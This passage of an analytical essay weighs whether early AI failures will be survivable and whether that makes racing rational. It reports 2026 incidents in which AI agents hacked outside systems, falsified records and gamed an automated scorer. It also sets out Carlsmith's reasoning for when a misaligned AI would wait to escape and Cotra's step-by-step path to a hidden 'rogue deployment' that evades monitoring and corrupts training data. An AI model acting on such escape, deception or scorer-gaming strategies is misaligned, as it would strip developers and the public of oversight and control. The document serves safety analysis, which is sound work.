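| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | 83 days to the agency, about 3 months to the public | Access to non-public files; no known loss of patient data | No known intervention; the agency worked on the flaw in September |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, June | OpenAI, in September | Over 2 months | Someone else's money spent | No known intervention |

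The delays for Hugging Face are measured from July 11, when agents entered its production systems. That incident was by far the largest of the four and became public soonest, probably because Hugging Face had a capable security team and announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. In the cases where OpenAI could choose when to disclose, disclosure took months.

### What the record supports

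Humanity has survived every recorded incident, which is some evidence that AI failures are survivable, though weaker evidence than it appears. If *n* incidents are independent and each has the same probability *p* of being terminal, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For METR's 44 incidents, that chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 7%, so surviving all 44 would be fairly good evidence that *p* is lower. By the same test, surviving OpenAI's 19 cases would only rule out values above about 15%, while surviving 30,000 incidents would rule out values above about one in 10,000.

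The answer therefore depends almost entirely on what one counts as an incident, and the incidents were not equally dangerous. Adding ten thousand cases of an agent spending a stranger's cryptocurrency, which could not have ended civilisation, would lower the calculated risk without providing any information about a system capable of doing so.

The incident record is also subject to a selection effect. If an AI failure had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so any list of incidents that someone can read will contain no extinctions, whether the risk was one in a million or one in three. The effect is weaker for terminal failures that people survive, since survivors could in principle record them. But they might not recognise what had happened, and a system that controlled their institutions could also control their records.

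For the incidents of 2026, the more important gap is the cases that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's staff found the Medicare agent almost two months after it acted, in a search that they might never have made without the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders made the wiki public. Mills's sources expected the total to grow well beyond tens of thousands as the investigations continued. When people find more cases each time they look harder, they probably haven't found them all. Other companies may also have undiscovered cases, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests.

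It's hard to know whether the missing cases would make the record look more or less serious. Many are probably dull, such as an agent that probed a website, got nowhere and stopped. Others may be missing because the agents hid them well, and those are the worrying ones. An agent that had set itself up somewhere and was still running would also be missing. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators, doubts that the next serious warning will be as clear as this one.

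The record also mostly covers tests with safeguards turned off, which probably makes it look worse than ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI therefore regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off. OpenAI's finding is reassuring for people who use ChatGPT at work, but less so for anyone worried about the most capable systems, because companies have to test each new model before they know which safeguards it needs. The agent in the Medicare case was also looking up medical spending, not taking a hacking test.

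Finally, the systems involved were weaker than future systems will be. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already replaced as its flagship by October. Its agents got in one another's way, and their main plan depended on a mistaken belief about the scorer. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

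The agents also showed no sign of disguising their chain of thought, which OpenAI's new monitoring relies on. Recovering from a similar attack would be much harder if the agents tried to deceive investigators.

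## Are the first serious failures more likely to be survivable than terminal?

The AI failures of 2026 were recoverable partly because the systems involved were too weak or too careless to do anything worse. Early failures will often be recoverable for the same reason, since weaker systems come before stronger ones and are easier to stop. This is a good reason to expect the world to survive its first serious AI failure, but not to expect it to survive later ones, because more capable systems will be harder to stop and better at judging when to act.

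### Weaker systems fail first

Joseph Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that we should expect trouble from weak systems first. He says they are more likely to misbehave where someone will catch them, because they are worse at predicting what people will notice, and they are also easier to stop. For example, a laboratory that sees its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down.

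The argument works best if capabilities grow in small steps. The first model able to cause a disaster would then be only slightly more capable than one that could not, and the people facing it would have had practice with its predecessors. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expects that if progress is gradual, people will notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and hopes they would then stop building systems that kept failing.

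With so many AI agents running in so many places, a clumsy one will probably try something serious before a careful one succeeds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of its models at work, which found four cases where the models had broken into other organisations' systems. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that agents took sustained action against real people during one of its own hacking tests, and describes the incident as one of several across the sector.

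There is also a statistical reason to expect early attempts to fail. Suppose a hundred misaligned systems each estimate their chance of escaping, and each tries only if its estimate is above 80%. The systems that try will disproportionately be those that overestimated their chances, so they will fail more often than they expect. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overvalued the prize. A very capable system might correct for this, as experienced bidders do.

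### Misbehaviour is easier than takeover

An AI agent may need only one security flaw to cause an incident, but it would need a long series of successes to take over the world. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the route from a dangerous AI process to a permanent loss into six steps. The process must cause real harm, the harm must spread, attempts to stop it must fail, a catastrophe for civilisation must follow, recovery must fail, and the loss must be permanent. They want separate evidence for each step. For example, an agent's escape from a test environment is evidence about the start of the route, but it provides little evidence about whether people could recover from a catastrophe.

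If each of the six steps had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had happened, the chance of all six happening would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. At 90% per step, it would be 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a long route can give a lot of protection when each step is uncertain, and much less when each step is likely. A more capable system would probably do better at most of the steps, so their chances would tend to rise together.

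Carlsmith lists some of the obstacles a misaligned system would face. It would have to hack through the defences in use at the time, which other AI systems might help run. It would need computers and money, and large projects would be hard to hide. It might outperform the best individual workers but still lose to the best organisations using the best tools. Other misaligned systems might compete with it, though they might also cooperate.

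For now, AI systems' limited capabilities seem to protect people more than safeguards do. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its report.

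That judgement supports the view that current failures are survivable, but it also suggests that this could change soon. The risk was low in July because the models' capabilities were limited, and companies are spending enormous sums to make them more capable.

### Why a capable system might wait

A misaligned system that understood what would happen if people caught it would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid the clean-up.

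Suppose a system could try to escape today with a 5% chance of success, or wait a year and try with a 60% chance. In the meantime its developers might retrain it and change its goals. If the chance that its goals survive the year is *s*, waiting gives it a 0.6*s* chance of escaping with those goals intact. If *s* is one half, that chance is 30%, so it should wait. It should try now only if *s* is below about 8%. A system whose developers were about to replace it might therefore try despite the poor odds and fail, which would give people a warning.

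AI companies replace their models every few months, which is some reason to expect systems to be impatient. But a system might not need to survive if its successors would carry on its project. In the July 2026 incident, some of OpenAI's agents set traps to learn how the automated scorer worked, even though a trap could ruin the task of the agent that set it and the information could help only other agents. Most of the volunteers had little to lose, and the agent that first suggested the traps backed out of a riskier version. Even so, agents running on a different model later found the first group's messages and completed a method of cheating that the first group couldn't get working.

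Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer as capability rises, whether or not alignment has improved. More capable systems can better predict which attempts people will detect and stop, so they make fewer attempts that fail. A decline in incidents could therefore mean that systems are better aligned or that they are waiting until an attempt is more likely to succeed. Observers might still conclude that developers have fixed the earlier problems, or that the earlier models misbehaved only because they were stupid.

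Repairs can make this worse, because fixing one recoverable failure can make the next harder to see. Carlsmith points out that if developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid lies that they would detect, and the training itself may teach it which lies those are.

He also raises the possibility that the period of visible failures will be very short or never happen. Understanding why power is useful and understanding how to avoid getting caught may be closely related skills. If so, a system that acquired the first would soon acquire the second, even if its overall capabilities were growing gradually. The incidents of 2026 seem to rule out the possibility of no visible failures at all, though the agents involved were mostly trying to pass a test rather than gain power for its own sake.

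Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, because a system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. They think a clear AI disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

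They also reject the idea that damage will increase in proportion to capability. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. If they are right, small failures could continue almost until the terminal one.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with optimists that the first clear disaster will probably be survivable, but they expect people to learn less from it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to particular wires and redesign the cabin. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without knowing what caused it. This is a serious objection to relying on trial and error,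 because surviving a failure makes the next system safer only if someone finds the fault.

Their claim about clumsy mistakes is less convincing for systems that aren't superintelligent. AI abilities are uneven, and OpenAI's agents could break into a company while barely reasoning about who might investigate. A system could be dangerous in some ways and still be incompetent enough in others to get caught.

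### Jumps and hidden failures

The case for survivable failures also depends on people having enough time to understand a weak system's failure and respond before a strong one fails, even if every weak system fails first. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement that ends in a profound jump in capabilities. During such a loop, a system that people could easily contain might come only weeks before one they could not.

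Some evidence suggests that such a loop may be getting closer. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. These findings are consistent, since a warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. But they suggest that the period in which low capability keeps people safe could be short.

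Progress can cause this problem without breaking from past trends. Carlsmith distinguishes fast progress from discontinuous progress, meaning progress much faster than past trends predict. If the trend is steep, people could predict every step and still have no time to respond. He also thinks serious risk could arise without any jump, for instance if several misaligned systems gradually came to run most of the economy.

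A failure can't serve as a warning if nobody notices it. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company's first search for such cases, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The model had not hidden anything. Its testers had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test was connected to the internet by mistake.

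The much larger search that followed found no other incident as severe, which is reassuring about Anthropic's past tests. But an automated filter first reduced the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Anthropic's own model, Claude, then reviewed. The result therefore depends on Claude's judgement and honesty about the work of other versions of itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow.

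The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier AI systems are becoming harder to oversee.

Hidden failures are hard to classify in advance as recoverable or terminal. If an AI system has established itself somewhere unnoticed, no one has been hurt yet, but the system is still out of human control. Whether people can regain control depends on who finds it and when.

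### Cotra's argument about the last clear warning

Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, concluded in August 2026 that it might be the clearest warning of a loss of control that anyone ever gets. She explains why in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The July agents were very capable but barely thought about people. They worked hard to deceive an automated scorer because the published description of the test had led them to expect one.
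2. This indifference to people was probably an accident of the test. If the description had mentioned human reviewers, the agents might have started an equally ambitious project to fool those reviewers. They could have read staff messages to see whether anyone was suspicious, limited their activity to avoid alarms and tampered with monitoring tools. None of this is obviously harder than what they actually did.
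3. Slightly more capable agents would have a strong reason to set up a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on the company's computers that no person launched or monitors. The July agents had fixed budgets and couldn't create more agents, but agents with administrator access might be able to.
4. A rogue deployment could grow stronger without doing any research of its own. Whenever the company trained a new model, the hidden agents could try to recruit it or corrupt its training data.
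5. As the company handed more of its research to AI, the hidden agents could gain control over the development of future models. If governments and armies had come to rely on those models, the loss of control could become terminal.
6. None of these steps has to harm an outsider. The July attack became public because the agents broke into another company, which they did not really need to do. A rogue deployment that stole computing power and corrupted training data might never cause such a visible event, and investigators might find only falsified records.

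Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment within six months, if they can't already, unless companies greatly improve their security. Counting from the end of August, that means by about the end of February 2027. Her forecast is for the third step, not for a takeover.

One reply is that OpenAI caused the attack by running bad tests, so better tests would prevent the next one. Cotra mostly agrees about the cause. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had trained its agents to be very persistent. She wants companies to stop training models on tasks that reward cheating, because penalising the cheating afterwards may teach models to hide it. But an agent also broke out and cheated in a biology task, where OpenAI had failed to provide a working version of a tool the agent needed. Customers will also give agents impossible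 tasks, usually without knowing it.

The agents were also fairly easy to catch once they became conspicuous on July 19. Cotra considers their lack of interest in people one of the most important mitigating factors. She doubts it will last, because the same models write poetry and advise users about their families, so they understand people quite well when a task calls for it.

Because computing power is expensive, a company would probably notice a large rogue deployment, but it could more easily miss a small one. Cotra imagines between 100 and 10,000 hidden agents, and the July agents, whose numbers fell within that range, went unnoticed for days. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, mentions that the agents at Hugging Face had built a group of processes across 11 machines that restarted themselves when someone deleted them.

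People may also have more time than Cotra fears. Patel suspects that AI will not begin improving itself in earnest until the 2030s. Cotra agrees that extra time would give people more chances to notice a rogue deployment, but says it is not obvious they would catch one even if progress took twice as long, since the hidden agents could wait too.

The argument's most persuasive point is that later warnings may be less clear. Future agents will probably pay more attention to people, and a failure that stays inside one company is easier to miss or explain away. The argument is less persuasive as a reason to think that the July attack was the last clear warning, because every step after the second could go wrong for the agents. If security staff discovered a rogue deployment in its second week, that would be another warning, arguably clearer than the Hugging Face attack. Several companies are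 running many agents, so at least one attempt of this kind will probably fail in public before another succeeds in secret. That depends on how well companies look for such attempts and whether they disclose what they find.

### Four generations of models

A hypothetical example shows how the arguments for and against expecting the first serious failure to be survivable can both be right. Suppose companies release four generations of AI models, each more capable than the last. Each generation can have a recoverable failure, a terminal failure, or neither. Recoverable failures become less likely as capability grows, partly because the systems get better at avoiding detection, while terminal failures become more likely.

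| Generation | Chance of a recoverable failure | Chance of a terminal failure | Chance of reaching this generation with no failure | First failure happens here and is recoverable | First failure happens here and is terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 100% | 30.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 1% | 69.9% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | 48.2% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 10% | 15% | 36.2% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
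| Total | | | | 64.2% | 8.6% |

The fourth column comes from multiplying the chances that nothing went wrong in earlier generations. For example, the chance of reaching generation 3 without a failure is 0.699 × 0.69, or 48.2%. Multiplying that by generation 3's 20% chance of a recoverable failure gives 9.6%.

The world would probably survive its first AI failure. There is a 72.8% chance that at least one failure happens, and a 64.2% chance that one happens and the first is recoverable. So if a failure occurs, there is about an 88% chance that the first one is recoverable.

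Now suppose that nobody responds to recoverable failures, and companies release all four generations whatever happens. The world avoids a terminal failure only if it gets through every generation without one:

0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.80

The chance of a terminal failure in this example is therefore about 20%. More than half of that, 11.5 percentage points, comes from cases where people had already survived at least one failure and carried on. In the other 8.6 points, the first failure is terminal.

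The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody responds to a recoverable failure. If the first one led people to take precautions that halved the chance of a terminal failure in every later generation, the total terminal risk would fall from 20% to about 14.5%. If it made everyone stop for good, the risk would fall to 8.6%, which is the chance that a terminal failure happens before any recoverable one.

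People can respond only to failures they notice. If half of the recoverable failures went undetected, a policy of stopping permanently after the first known failure would leave a 13.6% risk of terminal failure. The first failure would still be recoverable 88% of the time in all of these cases, because neither the response nor the detection rate affects which kind comes first.

The example is simplified. It treats the generations as independent, apart from the response, although a flaw that survives from one model to the next would link them. It also stops at four generations, which companies are unlikely to do. The figures for terminal failure matter most and are the least certain, because nobody has direct data on them. Someone who put the chance of terminal failure at only 1% even in the fourth generation would get a much smaller total, and the incidents of 2026 couldn't prove them wrong.

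### "The first failure" and "failure"

The claim that the first serious failure will probably be survivable is well supported, because weak systems come first. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as pessimistic as anyone writing on the subject, expect any clear early disaster to come from a weak system. But a survivable first failure wouldn't establish that failures in general will be survivable, since that claim covers every system anyone will build, including ones much more capable than any that has failed so far.

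The two claims are easy to confuse because the evidence for the first accumulates in public. Each time people recover from an incident, it becomes more natural to think of AI failures as recoverable. In the example, a government that had seen nothing worse than recoverable failures in three generations might feel experienced when the fourth arrived, even though any failure in that generation would have a 60% chance of being terminal.

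## Does expecting recoverable failures make racing rational?

Expecting recoverable failures can make racing rational for a state that considers one AI system at a time. The case is much weaker over a whole race, because even a small chance of terminal failure per system adds up over many generations.

### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND (2025), reduces the race to one comparison between what a country gains by hurrying and what it risks. Their model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

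Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*, from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers loss of control as well as misuse and war between great powers.

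Suppose a country expects its rival to keep to the baseline. Its expected payoffs are:

- baseline: 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*
- accelerated: (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*

Accelerating is therefore better when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second. If this product is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable and the game is a stag hunt. When the rival accelerates, a country bears *c* whatever it does, so in this model it should always accelerate too.

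Under Abraham and colleagues' formula, restraint can be stable even when the perceived costs are smaller than the first-mover advantage, although their summary says that cooperation becomes more stable when the costs exceed it. Since *x* cannot be less than zero, a country can never gain more than half of *A* − *B* by accelerating. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, coming first is worth 60 more than coming second, but a country that accelerates alone gains only 0.2 × 60 = 12, so restraint is stable once *c* exceeds 12.

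Recoverable failures lower *c*. If failures are as likely as before but most of them are mild, the expected harm falls, and a country that preferred restraint may switch to racing. So the basic model supports the argument that recoverable failures make racing rational.

The model leaves out accidents before AGI, though, because the countries incur *c* only when AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation. Minor accidents might cause a public backlash that stalled a country's AI development, so the country would gain less by accelerating. Recoverable failures would then reduce the benefit of racing as well as its downside.

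A second version of the model has room for this. The countries play in rounds, and in each round there is a probability *p* that nobody builds AGI yet. Meanwhile they earn something from the AI they already have: *C* each if both keep to the baseline, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

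With the numbers above and *c* = 9, accelerating alone gains a country 3 in the one-round game. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the left side is 3/9, or about 0.33. Restraint is then stable if accidents push a lone racer's yearly earnings more than 0.33 below what it would earn under restraint. Frequent small failures can therefore discourage racing even if none is catastrophic. But a country that is ahead in AI also has better products to sell before AGI arrives, so *F* could easily be higher than *C* despite the accidents.

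### The payoffs in "Against racing to AGI"

*Against racing to AGI* starts from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind and revises them in three steps. The numbers below are one side's payoffs, and only their ranking matters.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
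| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a stag hunt. Two of the three steps between them change the game. According to the paper, winning is unlikely to bring domination, since a small lead may not be enough and a rival could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. The paper also argues that cooperation is likely to reduce the risks for everyone. The other step, counting the dangers of a race, does not change the game because it lowers only the payoff when both sides race.

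This makes the paper's case for restraint less sensitive to recoverable failures than RAND's. If failures were mild, one might raise the payoff for mutual racing from 1 back to 2, and the last row would still be a stag hunt. One might also lower the payoff for cooperation from 5, because cooperation is worth less when there is less danger to avoid. If it fell to 3, a state would be indifferent between holding back and racing alone.

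The tables also favor racing because they never reduce a lone racer's payoff for the chance that its own system ruins it. The paper mentions in a footnote that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, but sets the point aside.

### A two-state game

Suppose, as an invented example, that two states each get 6 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 2. If both race, each gets 5. Racing also brings a chance of an AI failure that harms both states equally. That chance is 20% if one state races and 25% if both do.

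Suppose that every failure is terminal and each state loses 50 when one occurs. The expected loss is 10 with one racer and 12.5 with two. Now suppose that nine failures in ten are recoverable, with a loss of only 5, while the tenth still brings a loss of 50. The average loss per failure is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5, so the expected loss falls to 1.9 with one racer and about 2.4 with two.

| What a state does | Every failure costs 50 | Nine failures in ten cost 5 |
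|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 6 | 6 |
| Races alone | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 1.9 = 8.1 |
| Holds back while its rival races | 2 − 10 = −8 | 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 5 − 12.5 = −7.5 | 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 |

When every failure costs 50, the game is a stag hunt. If its rival holds back, a state gets 6 by holding back too and 0 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −8 by holding back and −7.5 by racing. Because racing gains only 0.5 in that case, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 8% chance that its rival will.

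When most failures are recoverable, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though the prize and the frequency of failure stay the same. Racing yields 8.1 rather than 6 if the rival holds back, and 2.6 rather than 0.1 if the rival races.

With these numbers, the better choice switches when the average loss from a failure is 20, which happens when two thirds of failures are recoverable. Expecting recovery can therefore change what a sensible government does, even when recovery is far from certain.

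Racing is rational here only for each state individually. A state that races alone gains 2.1 compared with mutual restraint, while its rival loses 5.9. If both race, each ends up with less than half of what it would have had under mutual restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction by dividing the incentive to race into impatience, the danger that a racer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A treaty would be worth having even if everyone agreed that failures were survivable, but it would need enforcement because each side would want to break it.

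A race can even leave everyone with a negative payoff, as in the −7.5 cell. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds a similar result in a model of competing companies. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

If failures are minor enough and harm only the racer, the dilemma can disappear. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe development moves a player forward 1.5 steps a round and safe development moves them forward one. Each player earns 2 a round if both choose unsafe development and 1 if both choose safe development, so neither gains much from mutual caution during the rounds. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 but faces a risk of a private setback. As the title indicates, players took more risks when they fell behind,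 which suggests that a state losing the race may be the least interested in safety.

### Ten generations instead of one

The two-state game counts only one failure, although a race involves many systems. Look at the terminal failures alone. A lone racer has a 20% chance of failure, and a tenth of failures are terminal, so its chance of a terminal failure is 2%. If it needs ten generations of AI to win the prize and each carries that 2% chance, the total is

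1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If terminal failure means a loss of 50, the expected loss from racing alone is about 9. Racing alone is then worth about 1, compared with 6 for mutual restraint. If both states race, the chance of terminal failure is 2.5% per generation, or about 22% over ten generations, so the expected loss is about 11.

| What a state does | Payoff over ten generations |
|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 6 |
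| Races alone | 10 − 9.1 = 0.9 |
| Holds back while its rival races | 2 − 9.1 = −7.1 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 5 − 11.2 = −6.2 |

The game is a stag hunt again, even though nine in ten failures are still recoverable. These figures also leave out the recoverable failures, which, at a loss of 5 each, would lower a lone racer's payoff by roughly another 8 over the ten generations.

Racing alone is worth 4 more than restraint, and a terminal failure subtracts 50, so racing alone is the better choice only if the total chance of a terminal failure stays below 8%. Over ten generations, that allows a risk of about 0.8% per generation. A government would need to be very confident in its engineers to claim a risk that low, and nobody knows how to measure that risk.

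*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, gives a general rule for such thresholds. If winning is worth *W*, doom is worth −*D* and a world where nobody builds superintelligence is worth zero, a state whose rival has stopped should also stop when the chance of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. At the 10% threshold, a state that considered only the next generation's 2% risk would race, while one that considered the 18% risk across all ten generations would stop if its rival did.

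Other work suggests the same. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma and finds that adding cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the danger continues after the first AGI, since a serious misalignment might appear only in a more powerful successor. If so, the risk may need to be counted over more than ten generations.

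In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) treat the danger as continuous. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading company's AI passes the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and this risk never falls as the AI gets further above the threshold. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until the threshold catches up.

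In the simplest case the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. The outcome then depends on how that risk compares with two cut-offs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, both a race and a safe pace are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a safe pace is stable and an all-out race is not.

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed of AI development. *α* measures how much a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* how much its rival's progress lowers them. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Only permanent disasters count towards the risk, so a high share of recoverable failures would reassure the companies only if permanent disasters were also rare. Fudenberg and Koh designed the model for companies but think its results might also apply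 to the United States and China.

The series objection is not decisive, partly because it is weaker late in a race. Suppose a state has survived six generations and needs four more. Its remaining expected loss is about 3.9, slightly less than the 4 it would gain by finishing alone. A race that was a bad bet at the start can become a good one near the end, because the state has already taken most of the risk. This assumes that every generation is equally dangerous. If the most capable systems are the most dangerous, the last four generations carry the most risk, and the remaining expected loss could exceed the gain.

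The prize may also be spread across generations. Each generation adds about 1 in expected terminal losses, so carrying on could be worthwhile at every step if each one brought medical or economic benefits worth much more than that.

The 18% figure also assumes that the risks from each generation are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that the developers' whole approach to alignment is unsound and will eventually fail, and that otherwise it is safe. Then the total risk is 2% however many generations they build. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Successive models share many methods, so some risks would not add up, but each new ability also creates new ways to fail.

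### Do failures teach developers how to align later systems?

The risk would also add up more slowly if developers learned from each failure. If they halved the chance of a terminal failure with every generation, starting from 2%, the total over ten generations would be about 4%. The expected loss would then be 2, racing alone would be worth 8, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much developers learn from recoverable failures.

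*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) already quotes the view that AI systems will probably fail in survivable ways first and that "presumably we will learn from that and not just hack around it". The survey replies that waiting for problems to appear works only for a limited time, and that this approach doesn't account for how hard a runaway system would be to stop.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker gives a fuller version, which *Nicholas Decker in Hell* quotes at length. Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require inspections for it. Engineers also test new designs and add backups before anything goes wrong. Decker doubts that pausing AI to research alignment would achieve much, because researchers learn what is wrong with systems by working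 with them.

The essay answers with a story in which demons enslave Decker. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength. When he asks how they will prevent a revolt, they reply that beatings have always worked. But the beatings worked because he was weaker than the demons, so they can infer little from his good behaviour about what the stronger copies will do.

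This is a fair objection to the aviation comparison, because AI agents, unlike engines, can hide their faults from inspectors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already been through ordinary alignment training, including training against deception, and some still falsified records. The essay concedes in a footnote that the attack is weaker evidence than it might seem, because models that learn this kind of misbehaviour in training don't seem to carry it readily into other settings, and companies may stop setting them impossible tasks.

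Decker's approach should work reasonably well for faults such as a coding agent deleting a database, where the cause doesn't change while engineers look for it. It is much less reliable for systems that behave differently when they expect an inspection, which are the systems most likely to cause a terminal failure.

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* points out that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time. The engineers behind the moon landing, for example, practised in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real mission. So the central disagreement is whether failures in weak AI systems are similar enough to those in strong ones to learn from. Carlsmith's main worry is that AI systems might work against attempts to learn about their motives. Success with one very dangerous system would not end the problem, since developers might then build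 a more powerful one.

*All Technical Alignment Plans Are Steps in the Dark* argues that every technical plan has this weakness, because researchers develop methods without feedback from the systems that matter most and then hope the methods will generalise. Bumpers, a plan published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, relies on the more optimistic hypothesis that if an early AGI is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this beforehand. If that is right, developers can learn from dangerous systems without waiting for them to fail, though they would still have to act on what they found.

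Learning from failures could even make things worse. *AI Safety* (2024) describes a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her is a mistake, because she will climb higher and fall further. In the same way, repairs to weak AI systems might delay the first serious failure until the systems are more powerful. The argument is valid if the fall is certain, but if repairs also make a terminal failure less likely, the total risk may still go down.

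### Lessons need time

Even good lessons help only if developers have time to apply them. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a race that doubles the speed of AI development. Researchers would then have half as long to do safety research with systems at any given level of capability before stronger ones replace them.

Suppose a developer needs nine months to work out why a model failed and build a remedy into its successor. If the developer releases a new generation every year, the remedy is ready in time for the next one. If a race cuts the interval to six months, the next generation comes out without the remedy. The developer can add it to the generation after that, but by then the intervening model may have failed in a new way. This is one reason Carlsmith thinks warning shots are more useful when they come early.

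Advocates of racing can reasonably reply, as the same paper acknowledges, that slowing AI development would also slow alignment research, because researchers need advanced models to study and can use them to do some of the research. Researchers may well learn less per year if development slows, but safety depends on how much they learn before AI reaches the next, more dangerous level of capability. A race gives them better models sooner but less time with each. It also makes their findings less useful, because discovering that a model is unsafe does little good if the developer feels unable to stop.

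Under a proposal covered in Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", partly to allow more time to work on problems such as loss of control.

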